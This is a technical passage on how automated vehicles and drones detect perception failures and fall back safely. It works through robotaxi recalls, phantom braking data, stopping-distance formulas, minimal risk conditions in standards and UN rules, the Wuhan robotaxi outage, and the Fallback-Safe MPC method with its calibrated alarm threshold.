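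NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. Six times in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognize, which was a perception failure. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which would be a planning failure, "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone, which would be a perception failure. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each failure.

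The remedy for the 3,871 affected vehicles improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority, and makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one. The last change adds a degraded mode that does not require certainty. It should make recognition errors less dangerous but cause some needless slowing.

Waymo resumed freeway trips on June 25. In November, California banned its robotaxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. On November 20 it announced another recall, over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. In one incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan blames how the software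 interpreted an unusual situation, which would make this more a failure of planning than of sensing, but he cites no technical finding.

The smoke case is the hardest to classify. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene obscured by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard inside the scene and tried to steer away before stopping, then backed out with guidance from a remote employee. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox found no other event of this kind.

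The car did not detect the smoke in time, but the failure could have been in perception or in the monitor, because smoke is both an obstacle to drive around and a reason to distrust the sensors. Zoox did not disclose which part of its software was responsible for detecting it. It is also unclear whether the old software could detect smoke at all. Zoox's amended report of July 16 refers to improving an existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke. In a company statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the update instead adds that ability to the detection of emergency scenes, in which case the car had no smoke detection that could have failed.

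Zoox identified a perception failure more specifically a year earlier, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). It explained that a stopped or very slow robotaxi could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off.

### Braking for nothing

When a car brakes on an empty road, the driver can't easily tell which of two errors caused it. One is a false detection, in which the perception system reports an object that isn't there and the controller brakes for it. A good monitor would catch this error. The other is a false alarm from the monitor itself, which triggers a needless fallback. The repair depends on which error occurred, because raising the monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more false detections reach the controller.

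In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 cars, and no collisions. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in its lane lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

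Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. These reports suggest false detections, such as a network classifying a shadow as an obstacle, but NHTSA did not determine a cause. It did find that some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch to cameras alone.

NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated danger. If a car loses 15 mph in two seconds, a car behind it that keeps its speed gets about 7 m closer in that time and another 7 m closer each second after that. This is harmless only if the gap is long enough. Reports had also fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates to address the braking, though publicity also influenced the number of complaints. NHTSA explicitly says that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

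Sudden braking can injure people without any collision. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarizes a September 2026 investigation by the news site TechCrunch, which used data from the US workplace safety agency. Dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash, from sudden stops and other driving errors. Hard braking, often for debris that did not exist, was the most common cause. The data are incomplete because employers have to report only some injuries, and an injury rate cannot be calculated without the number of hours driven.

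Errors other than a monitor's false alarm can also make a car brake abruptly. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless objects beside the road. In these cases the object is real, but the car misjudges what it is or whether it matters. In a 2024 incident, a Zoox vehicle wrongly predicted a collision with a road user approaching fast from behind and braked too hard, according to a filing published by NHTSA. Zoox contractors also told TechCrunch that the software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. A monitor may have ordered those stops, or the software may have crashed. None of these accounts clearly documents a monitor's false alarm.

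The reason a car stopped can remain unknown even after a fatal crash. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped on freeways in Arizona and Florida, and other vehicles hit them. Both Tesla drivers died, and Tesla's crash reports list driver assistance as engaged, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*. The cars may have braked for objects that weren't there. Or driver assistance may have stopped them because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill, in which case the fallback itself was dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which happened because Tesla redacted the description of events and the software version as confidential.

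### What crash reports cannot show

A silent failure usually ends harmlessly. If FSD loses sight of the road in glare and no one is in the way, the car drives out of the glare and nobody files a report. If one silent failure in 1,000 led to a crash, nine crashes would correspond to about 9,000 silent failures, but the real ratio is unknown. Crash reports also omit most cases in which the monitor warned in time, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of failures it catches.

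Needless braking is much easier to notice than a missed detection, because the driver feels it every time. It led to thousands of complaints about Tesla's cars but no known collisions, while NHTSA learned of the cars' failures in poor visibility from a handful of crashes. A manufacturer that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to make its software less sensitive. NHTSA seems to be looking for this effect. It asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to state whether those changes caused more missed detections.

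Crash reports may not establish whether the system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in California and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed his account, and that nobody had shown poor visibility played a role.

Judging whether FSD is dangerous in fog also requires the number of miles it drives in fog, but Tesla publishes only totals. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with FSD, and about 2.1 million when people drive Teslas with active safety features on.

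A total like this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose FSD has one major collision per 6 million miles in clear conditions and one per 500,000 miles in fog, and drives 1% of its miles in fog. In 100 million miles, it has 16.5 collisions in clear conditions and 2 in fog, or one per 5.4 million miles overall. This is within Tesla's published range, even though FSD's collision rate is 12 times as high in fog. People also crash more in fog, so a fair comparison with human drivers would also need their mileage and collisions in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or visibility.

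## Slowing, pulling over and stopping

A ground vehicle can respond to an alarm with anything from slightly more careful driving to stopping. Waymo's car in San Antonio slowed down for floodwater when it should have stopped. A car that stops in a fast lane because of one blurred image overreacts. The designer therefore has to match the response, starting with the car's speed, to how much the car can still perceive.

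### How far the car can see limits its speed

A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. Let *R* be the usable sensing range, within which the perception system still reliably finds anything the car must not hit. Let *t* be the reaction time from the moment an obstacle comes within range until the brakes take hold, including any detection delay. At speed *v*, the car travels *vt* before it starts braking and another *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at *a*, so it needs

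$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R$$

The highest speed that satisfies this is

$$v_{max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2R}{a}} - t\right)$$

A car that reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s² can drive at up to 12 m/s with a range of 30 m, because it travels 12 m while reacting and 18 m while braking. If thicker fog cuts the range to 10.5 m, the maximum speed drops to 6 m/s.

| Speed | Range needed, *t* = 1 s | Range needed, *t* = 1.5 s |
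|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s (22 km/h) | 10.5 m | 13.5 m |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 30 m | 36 m |
| 18 m/s (65 km/h) | 58.5 m | 67.5 m |
| 24 m/s (86 km/h) | 96 m | 108 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 142.5 m | 157.5 m |

Half a second of extra detection delay at 12 m/s adds 6 m to the car's stopping distance. If the detection range is still 30 m, the car has to slow to 10.6 m/s to be able to stop within it. If it keeps driving at 12 m/s, it hits a stationary obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

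Bad weather often reduces braking as well as visibility. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², a 30 m sensing range allows a speed of at most 9.1 m/s. The formula also applies only to a stationary obstacle. If two cars meet on a single-lane road and each sees 30 m ahead, each has to stop within 15 m, which lowers the cap to 7.7 m/s.

The cap depends on an accurate estimate of *R*. If the car assumes 30 m but its actual range is 20 m, it drives at 12 m/s and hits a stationary obstacle at about 32 km/h. A car could estimate its range by measuring how far away it can detect signs and posts on its map. But a reflective sign is easier to detect than a pedestrian in dark clothes, so the car would have to use the range for whichever object it must stop for is hardest to detect. If the monitor fails to detect the fog, *R* stays at its clear-weather value and the car doesn't slow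 down.

### From lower speed to a stop in the lane

Lower speed is the mildest of several degraded modes and fallbacks, which designers can arrange as a ladder:

| Response | What changes | What the car still has to perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Speed stays below the cap for the current range | Obstacles within *R* |
| Wider gaps | More distance to the vehicle ahead | Distance and speed of that vehicle |
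| Fewer permitted maneuvers | No overtaking, lane changes or turns across traffic | Its own lane and the traffic in it |
| Pull over | Car leaves the traffic lane and stops | Free space beside the lane, and traffic beside and behind |
| Stop in lane | Car brakes along its current path | Very little, if the path is short |

Gaps have to grow because a car with poor perception reacts later. If the vehicle ahead travels at speed $v_l$ and can brake at $a_l$, the gap should be at least

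$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_l^2}{2a_l}$$

Suppose both vehicles drive at 12 m/s, and the one ahead can brake at 8 m/s² while the one behind can brake at 4 m/s². With a reaction time of 1 second, the gap has to be 12 + 18 − 9 = 21 m. With 1.5 seconds, it has to be 27 m.

Banning certain maneuvers narrows the ODD while the car is driving. Kröger and Brettin's *Automated vehicles* (2026) traces this idea to Colwell and colleagues, who proposed "restricted ODDs" in 2018 for vehicles with reduced capabilities. For example, a car that has lost its left-side radar could continue on a route without left turns.

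*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because systems degrade in different ways. A car with one dirty camera may be able to reach a parking lot, while a car that has lost all forward sensing may only be able to stop in its lane.

Of the fallbacks, stopping in the lane requires the least perception, but it usually leaves the car in the most dangerous place. Pulling over leaves the car somewhere safer but requires more perception than driving straight on. A system that waits until perception is nearly gone before pulling over probably can't do so safely.

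Slowing down can also be dangerous. If fog patches limit the car to 12 m/s on a highway where other vehicles still drive at 30 m/s, those vehicles approach it from behind at 18 m/s, and it is better for the car to take the next exit.

### Switching down quickly and back slowly

A common design for deciding when to switch modes is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. The complex controller handles normal operation and may contain neural networks that nobody can fully verify. The simple controller does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, but engineers can test it thoroughly. A decision module monitors the vehicle's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe.

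The module has to switch slightly early because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds while the car drives at 12 m/s, and the complex controller may accelerate at 2 m/s². Before the next check, the car can travel 1.2 m and add 0.8 m to its stopping distance, so the module needs a margin of about 2 m.

Simplex protects against a bad controller but not automatically against bad perception, because a decision module that relies on the same wrong estimate never switches to the simple controller. For perception failures, the runtime monitor's alarm also has to trigger the switch, and the simple controller has to work without the failed perception.

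A monitor's score can fluctuate from frame to frame, so designers often require an alarm to persist before the car responds. If the monitor checks ten frames per second and the car responds only after five alarms in a row, the response starts 0.4 seconds after the first alarm, and a car moving at 12 m/s travels 4.8 m in that time. It makes sense to vary the requirement with the response. Releasing the accelerator does little harm, so one frame may be enough, while a stop in the lane should require more evidence unless an obstacle is close.

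Hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, keeps a car from switching back and forth between modes. A car might slow to 12 m/s when its estimated range falls below 30 m, but speed up again only after the estimate has stayed above 40 m for ten seconds. If the estimate varies between 28 and 33 m, the car stays slow.

Slowing down may stop the alarm without removing its cause, so even a long wait without alarms doesn't prove that the car has recovered. A failing camera that produces blurred images at speed can produce sharp ones at 6 m/s. If the car treats the sharp images as proof of recovery, it speeds up, the blur returns, and the cycle repeats. The car therefore needs evidence that the cause is gone, such as a passed lens check or a measured improvement in visibility. It can also speed up in steps, so that any remaining fault shows up at moderate speed.

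The requirements for resuming operation are stricter after a full stop. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an onboard operator or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard for minimal risk maneuvers, always requires a person to be involved before operation resumes.

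The fault can affect both kinds of confirmation. A self-check that relies on the same cameras can repeat the original error, and Kröger and Brettin note that a remote operator gets data primarily from the stopped vehicle's own sensors.

### What the standards and the UN rules require

SAE J3016 defines the minimal risk condition but doesn't specify how safe it has to be. The commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society distinguishes two ways people use the term. The "attainable" condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given the limitations of its automated driving system. The "expected" condition is the state it should be able to reach given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, with no allowance for those limitations.

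The difference matters most when perception fails. Suppose a car with working brakes and steering loses its only side camera next to an empty shoulder, and stops in the lane because it can't check the shoulder. It has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. The commentary reads J3016 as currently defining the term in the attainable sense, although people often use it in the expected sense, and J3016 itself does so in places.

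ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers the fog case, both address fallback mechanisms and minimal risk maneuvers. According to Kröger and Brettin, however, they do so only until the vehicle has stopped.

ISO 23793-1 describes the maneuver for light vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5 and distinguishes stopping in the traffic lane from stopping on the road shoulder. According to ISO's summary of the standard (2024), it sets minimum requirements for controlling the vehicle and general principles for choosing between the two types of stop. It doesn't cover how the vehicle detects that it needs the maneuver, so a car could meet the standard and still never start the maneuver in fog.

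The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the new UN rules on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But in a treaty notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft and gives it the provisional number 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's member states object within six months, the text will be considered adopted and take effect on the same day. That period was still running in late 2026, so the text was not yet binding. A parallel set of technical rules takes effect only in countries that write it into their own law.

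The UN text uses the term "mitigated risk condition". A proposed explanation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state must be. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

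Manufacturers have some obligation to choose well among these options. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), another proposal, reads the rules as requiring every system that leaves its ODD to try to stop in a safe and legal location, whether or not a person is available to take over. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stop location, and manufacturers don't have to report stops in such places or conflicts that occur while the vehicle is stopped there.

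This fits the rules' general approach. At a March 2026 session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the draft rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and in-service monitoring. The manufacturer must therefore argue that its fallback is safe enough, and the approval authority must judge that argument. If nobody has to report bad stopping places, the authority may lack the data to check that argument later.

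### Is a stopped car safe?

Other vehicles can still hit a stopped car. Like the automated car, the drivers behind it must be able to stop within the distance they can see. Someone driving at 30 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If fog has made the automated car stop in its lane, the same fog may hide it until the driver is 60 m away. The driver then hits it at about 27 m/s (97 km/h). To stop in time, the driver would have needed to be going no faster than 19 m/s.

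Stopping in the middle of a maneuver can be worse than finishing it. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) examines a car that turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The study treats maximum braking as one of several responses and looks for the conditions under which it is safe. For example, a car traveling at 6 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop once the brakes take hold. It stops short of an oncoming lane that begins 6 m ahead, but if the lane begins 2 m ahead, the car stops with its front 2.5 m inside it, and driving on may be safer.

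Stopping on a rail crossing is almost never the right response. A train traveling at 30 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 450 m to stop, and it can't steer around the car. A 5 m car moving at 6 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to clear a 10 m danger zone. The car should enter only if it can finish crossing without new perception and there is room to stop on the far side.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that caused trouble by stopping. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. The same year, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of the city's North Beach district and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over because of severe weather, as designed, but some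 partly blocked traffic where they stopped, including in a ramp area.

The most serious cases in the collection involve blocked emergency vehicles. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. It obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand.

These reports show that a stop can do harm without a collision, but not how often this happens. Tandon and colleagues drew on news stories, hearings and a court case, so a harmless stop on a quiet street would not appear. They also assigned the causes themselves, as failures of perception, planning or control, without access to the companies' data. Many of the stops probably had little to do with failed perception. The researchers propose that vehicles should understand gestures and instructions from police and other people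 on the scene, which would help with a blocked ambulance but not with a truck approaching from behind in fog.

### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, and could not move. After a preliminary investigation, police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road while traffic passed on both sides. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars didn't pull over.

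Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out into the traffic. One saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Some people waited in their cars for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that online videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

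Baidu had still not published the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The most specific explanation is in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal. It says that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping on the spot. The commentary names no source, but its explanation fits passengers' accounts that customer service and an automated message both mentioned a network problem.

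If the explanation is right, the cars' perception still worked, cameras and lidars included, and they could have driven to the edge of the road or to a parking spot. Instead, the software used the response suited to a car with almost no perception left.

A designer who judges a stop acceptable because it is rare also has to check whether many cars could stop at once. Suppose each of 100 cars has an independent fault that makes it stop once in 1,000 hours. The city would see about one stopped car every ten hours, and traffic could cope. If the cars instead share a trigger, all 100 stop within minutes, block each other's way out and need help from the same staff. A power outage had a similar effect on Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025. Dense fog over a whole city could do the same to a fleet whose cars all use the same monitor and threshold.

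In June 2026, drafters finished the text of a proposed mandatory Chinese standard that addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, the standard would require an automated vehicle to control itself sensibly with its onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China restored its authorizations for robotaxis in July after months of suspension. In August, Apollo Go cars began carrying passengers again in some outer districts of Wuhan.

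### In the lane or on the shoulder

Few studies compare the two kinds of stop, and none of those described here has measured crash rates. Kröger and Brettin argue that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a highway, and that a traffic lane is usually unsafe because other vehicles approach so fast. They consider a stop in the lane less critical in towns and on rural roads, where the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars. They state that their diagram of the risks is an illustration without real values.

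They also explain why a car that has stopped in a lane can't always move somewhere safer. A remote operator who moves it to the shoulder might lose the connection halfway. The fault might make the car swerve into the next lane. Other drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car might not expect it to move.

How long the car will stand there affects the choice. Gyllenhammar and colleagues, as Kröger and Brettin summarize them, judge a minimal risk condition by how often the vehicle needs it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. For a single stop, the risk is roughly

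$$p_{move} + r\,T$$

where $p_{move}$ is the chance of a crash on the way to the stopping place, *r* the chance of a crash per minute of standing there and *T* the number of minutes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stopped car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit in the lane and a 1 in 100,000 chance on the shoulder. Suppose also that pulling over with damaged perception causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, while stopping in the lane adds almost no risk before the car comes to rest. Pulling over is then safer if the car will be stopped for more than about 11 minutes. After two hours, as in Wuhan, the total risk is about 1.2% in the lane and 0.2% on the shoulder. If someone can clear the car within five minutes, stopping in the lane is safer.

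*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) simulates how traffic is affected when a faulty vehicle leaves its lane and parks, braking either before or after it leaves the lane. Braking in the lane opened a larger gap in the traffic, and the remaining vehicles took longer to close it. Moving out first is therefore better for the traffic behind, if the car can detect where it is going.

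That condition is the main problem after a perception failure. Suppose a car at 12 m/s has a usable forward range of 30 m. If it pulls over while braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs 36 m, so it has to start before it can see the end of its path. If it first slows to 6 m/s in the lane and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², the final move takes only 12 m and 4 seconds, enough time to shift 3.5 m sideways at about 1 m/s. But slowing in the lane first disturbs traffic more. The car also has to know that no cyclist is beside it, and forward range doesn't help with that.

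A shoulder isn't always empty. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) analyzes a driverless vehicle that travels on the hard shoulder of a motorway. Under "safe halt", it estimates that such a vehicle meets an obstacle on the shoulder, such as a broken-down car, about once a week. It also considers the case where the vehicle stops in an acceleration or deceleration lane and cars entering or leaving the motorway hit it.

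*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) concludes that if a vehicle stops without analyzing its surroundings, the stop doesn't qualify as a minimal risk maneuver, because nobody has compared the risks. The stop may still end in a minimal risk condition, as any other maneuver may.

Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying stopped in the lane, as a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over while she was underneath it. The car dragged her about 6 m. This maneuver caused the further injury, although Tandon and colleagues describe the case as a sudden stop that made matters worse.

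Kröger and Brettin conclude that a remote operator may sometimes face two unacceptable options, leaving the car where it is or moving it. They suggest preventing this by limiting the operational design domain (ODD). A car should not drive on a road where its fallback would end in an unacceptable place, even if it can otherwise handle the road. For example, a car that detects thickening fog before a long bridge without a shoulder can still pull over, but 500 m later, on the bridge, it can only continue slowly or stop in the lane.

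## Planning so that a safe fallback always exists

Once the car in the fog is on the bridge, it can't pull over even if an alarm goes off. A planner can avoid this by checking before every move that a safe fallback will still be possible afterward.

Suppose a delivery drone crosses a 20 m wide road at 5 m/s and loses its camera-based position halfway across. Wind pushes it off course by an unknown amount, so it should land within 1.5 seconds. It can fly at most 7.5 m in that time, but the edge of the road is 10 m away, so every landing spot within reach is in traffic. A planner that required a safe landing spot within reach at every moment would have made the drone cross faster or at a narrower place.

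Ferreira and colleagues point out that most studies of learned monitors do not examine what happens after the alarm. Planners for spacecraft and cars already kept an escape maneuver available in case a thruster or sensor failed, but many were designed on the assumption that the robot detects every failure perfectly. Sinha and colleagues dropped this assumption in Fallback-Safe MPC, a method that combines such a planner with an imperfect monitor. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the robot to plan a short way ahead at each time step, carries out only the first input of the plan, and then plans again.

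### Safe without the lost information

The designer chooses the set $\mathcal{E}$ of tolerated perception errors and lists the measurements that stay accurate when the perception network fails. Sinha and colleagues write these measurements as $y = g(x)$, where $x$ is the robot's true state. They can't determine the full state alone, so the robot needs the network. A drone's internal sensors, for example, may give its tilt and velocity but not its position.

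A recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$ is a set of safe states in which the robot can stay using only these measurements. The rule that keeps it there is the recovery policy $\pi_R$. If *f* gives the next state and *w* is a disturbance such as wind, the two must satisfy

$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}_R \text{ and every } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ contains all disturbances the designer allows for. A drone that has landed in a field satisfies this with its motors off. It no longer needs to detect obstacles because it isn't moving.

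The simulations used three versions of this setup:

| | Drone landing by camera | Drone crossing a road | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error | 5 cm in each direction | 5 cm in each direction | 7° in heading, 1.3 m from the centerline |
| Accurate after the failure | Tilt, velocity, rotation rate | Tilt, velocity, rotation rate | Speed |
| Recovery set | At least 2 m above the ground | Landed beside the road | Stopped on the runway |
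| Recovery policy | Stay level and climb slowly | Motors off | Brakes on |

### Two plans with the same first step

At each step, the planner computes a normal plan *u*, which makes progress on the task, and a fallback plan $u^F$, which uses only the surviving measurements. Let $\mathcal{R}_k$ contain every state the robot might be in after *k* steps of the fallback plan, for all tolerated errors and all allowed disturbances. The planner solves

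$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\,u^F}\quad & C(\hat{x}_t, u, u^F) \\
\text{such that}\quad & \mathcal{R}_k \subseteq \mathcal{X} \quad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, T \\
& \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R \\
& u_t = u^F_t
\end{aligned}$$

The cost *C* is low when the normal plan makes good progress. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of safe states. The constraints require the fallback to stay in $\mathcal{X}$, end in the recovery set after *T* + 1 steps, and keep its inputs within the limits of the motors or brakes.

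For the aircraft, the fallback must be safe for all tolerated errors in the network's estimates. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and has to stay within 6 m of the centerline. Suppose it can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 6.25 m to stop. If the network estimates that the aircraft is pointing straight down the runway, its true heading may still be off by 7 degrees, which would carry it 0.76 m sideways while it brakes. It may also already be 1.3 m farther from the centerline than estimated. The fallback is therefore safe only if the estimated distance from the centerline is at most about 3.9 m. If the aircraft drifts toward this limit, the planner has to steer it back or slow it down, even though nothing has failed yet.

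The last constraint makes both plans begin with the same input, because the robot carries out one input before the monitor checks again. If that input belonged only to the normal plan, it could take the robot somewhere the rest of the fallback plan doesn't start from. With a shared first input, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid one step later.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step until it reaches the recovery set, and then applies the recovery policy. It doesn't compute a new plan, because its latest estimate may be wrong.

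### The alarm must come by the first fault

The safety theorem assumes that the optimization has a solution at the first step, that the monitor raises no alarm at that step, and that every perception error before the alarm lies in $\mathcal{E}$. Under these assumptions, the optimization has a solution at every step until the alarm, and the robot stays within its safety limits at all times, including after the alarm.

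The proof builds each fallback plan from the previous one. If the robot had a valid fallback plan a moment ago, it can drop the step it has just carried out and add one step of the recovery policy at the end. This gives a valid plan for the current moment, so the planner always has at least one fallback, though it may find a better one.

The third condition requires the alarm to come no later than the first fault, so the theorem allows no detection delay. An alarm even one step late voids the guarantee, however slightly the error exceeds the limit, whereas the car in the fog had 2.2 seconds to react. Designers can gain some time by calibrating the alarm to a smaller error than the planner tolerates, which helps if errors grow gradually.

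### Calibrating the alarm on recorded faults

Sinha and colleagues assume the monitor computes some anomaly score that is higher for more suspicious input. To set the threshold, engineers run trials in which they also record the robot's true state. In each trial, they find the first step at which the error leaves $\mathcal{E}$ and save the score from that step. Trials without a fault contribute no score.

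The method uses only one score per trial because scores within a trial depend strongly on each other, while separate trials can be independent. One score is also enough, since the theorem only requires an alarm no later than the first fault.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of saved scores and *δ* a risk level the designer chooses. During operation, the monitor compares the current score *a* with the saved ones and computes

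$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of saved scores above } a}{|\mathcal{A}| + 1}$$

with a random rule for ties. It raises an alarm if $q \le 1 - \delta$.

Suppose there are 39 saved scores and *δ* is 5%. The monitor raises an alarm unless at least 38 of the 39 saved scores are higher than the current one. If a new fault comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks. The monitor misses the fault if its score falls in one of the two lowest ranks, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%.

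The general bound is slightly looser:

$$P(\text{missed fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} + \text{TV}$$

This is the probability that no alarm comes by the first faulty step in a trial with a fault. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of faults in the trials and in operation. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Even with TV at zero, the second term sets a minimum number of recorded faults. For a total risk of 5%, 1/(|𝒜| + 1) must be below 0.05, so engineers need at least 20 faults. With 19, the second term equals the whole 5%, which leaves *δ* at zero, and the monitor always raises an alarm. With 20, it raises no alarm only when the current score is below all the saved scores.

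Twenty faults are far fewer than the thousands of images needed to train a network, but a car with one fault per 100 hours would need about 2,000 hours of driving to record them. The bound also holds only on average over the sets of faults that engineers might record. With 20 saved scores, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of faults, in which case the true miss rate is above 10%.

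The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is useless, because the monitor would then meet the required miss rate by raising alarms almost constantly. A better score reduces false alarms.

The distance TV is harder to deal with because engineers usually don't know what the new faults will look like, so they can't calculate it in advance. Suppose 80% of the faults in operation resemble the recorded ones, but 20% come from glare and produce scores unlike any in the trials. TV is then 0.2, and a bound of 5% becomes 25%. Sinha and colleagues show that TV is zero if the conditions stay the same and the robot uses the same planner in the trials as in operation. During those trials, an external system with access to the true state has to trigger the fallback at each fault, which also keeps the trials safe.

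The bound on missed faults limits the risk over a whole trip. If a third of trips contain a fault and the monitor misses at most 5% of those faults, at most about 1.7% of trips include a missed fault. The published safety guarantee doesn't include this reduction, so it allows for the full 5%.

### A drone over a road and an aircraft in bad weather

The drone simulations test only the planner, since the drone has a perfect monitor. In the first, the drone tries to land by camera, but its vision fails after 1.5 seconds, after which the position estimate jumps randomly within 10 m of the landing point. With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone breaks off the landing and climbs away, whereas it crashes with a standard planner that assumes the estimate is correct.

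In the second example, the drone has to reach a point across a 2 m wide road, and it must not land on the road. It can land safely on either side, so the planner solves the optimization once for each side and uses the solution with the lower objective value. The drone first keeps a landing spot on the near side within reach. It slows down as it approaches the road and crosses only once it has found a fallback that ends on the far side. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues also let the drone fly normally and look for a landing path only after the failure, starting from the last good estimate. That drone came down on the road.

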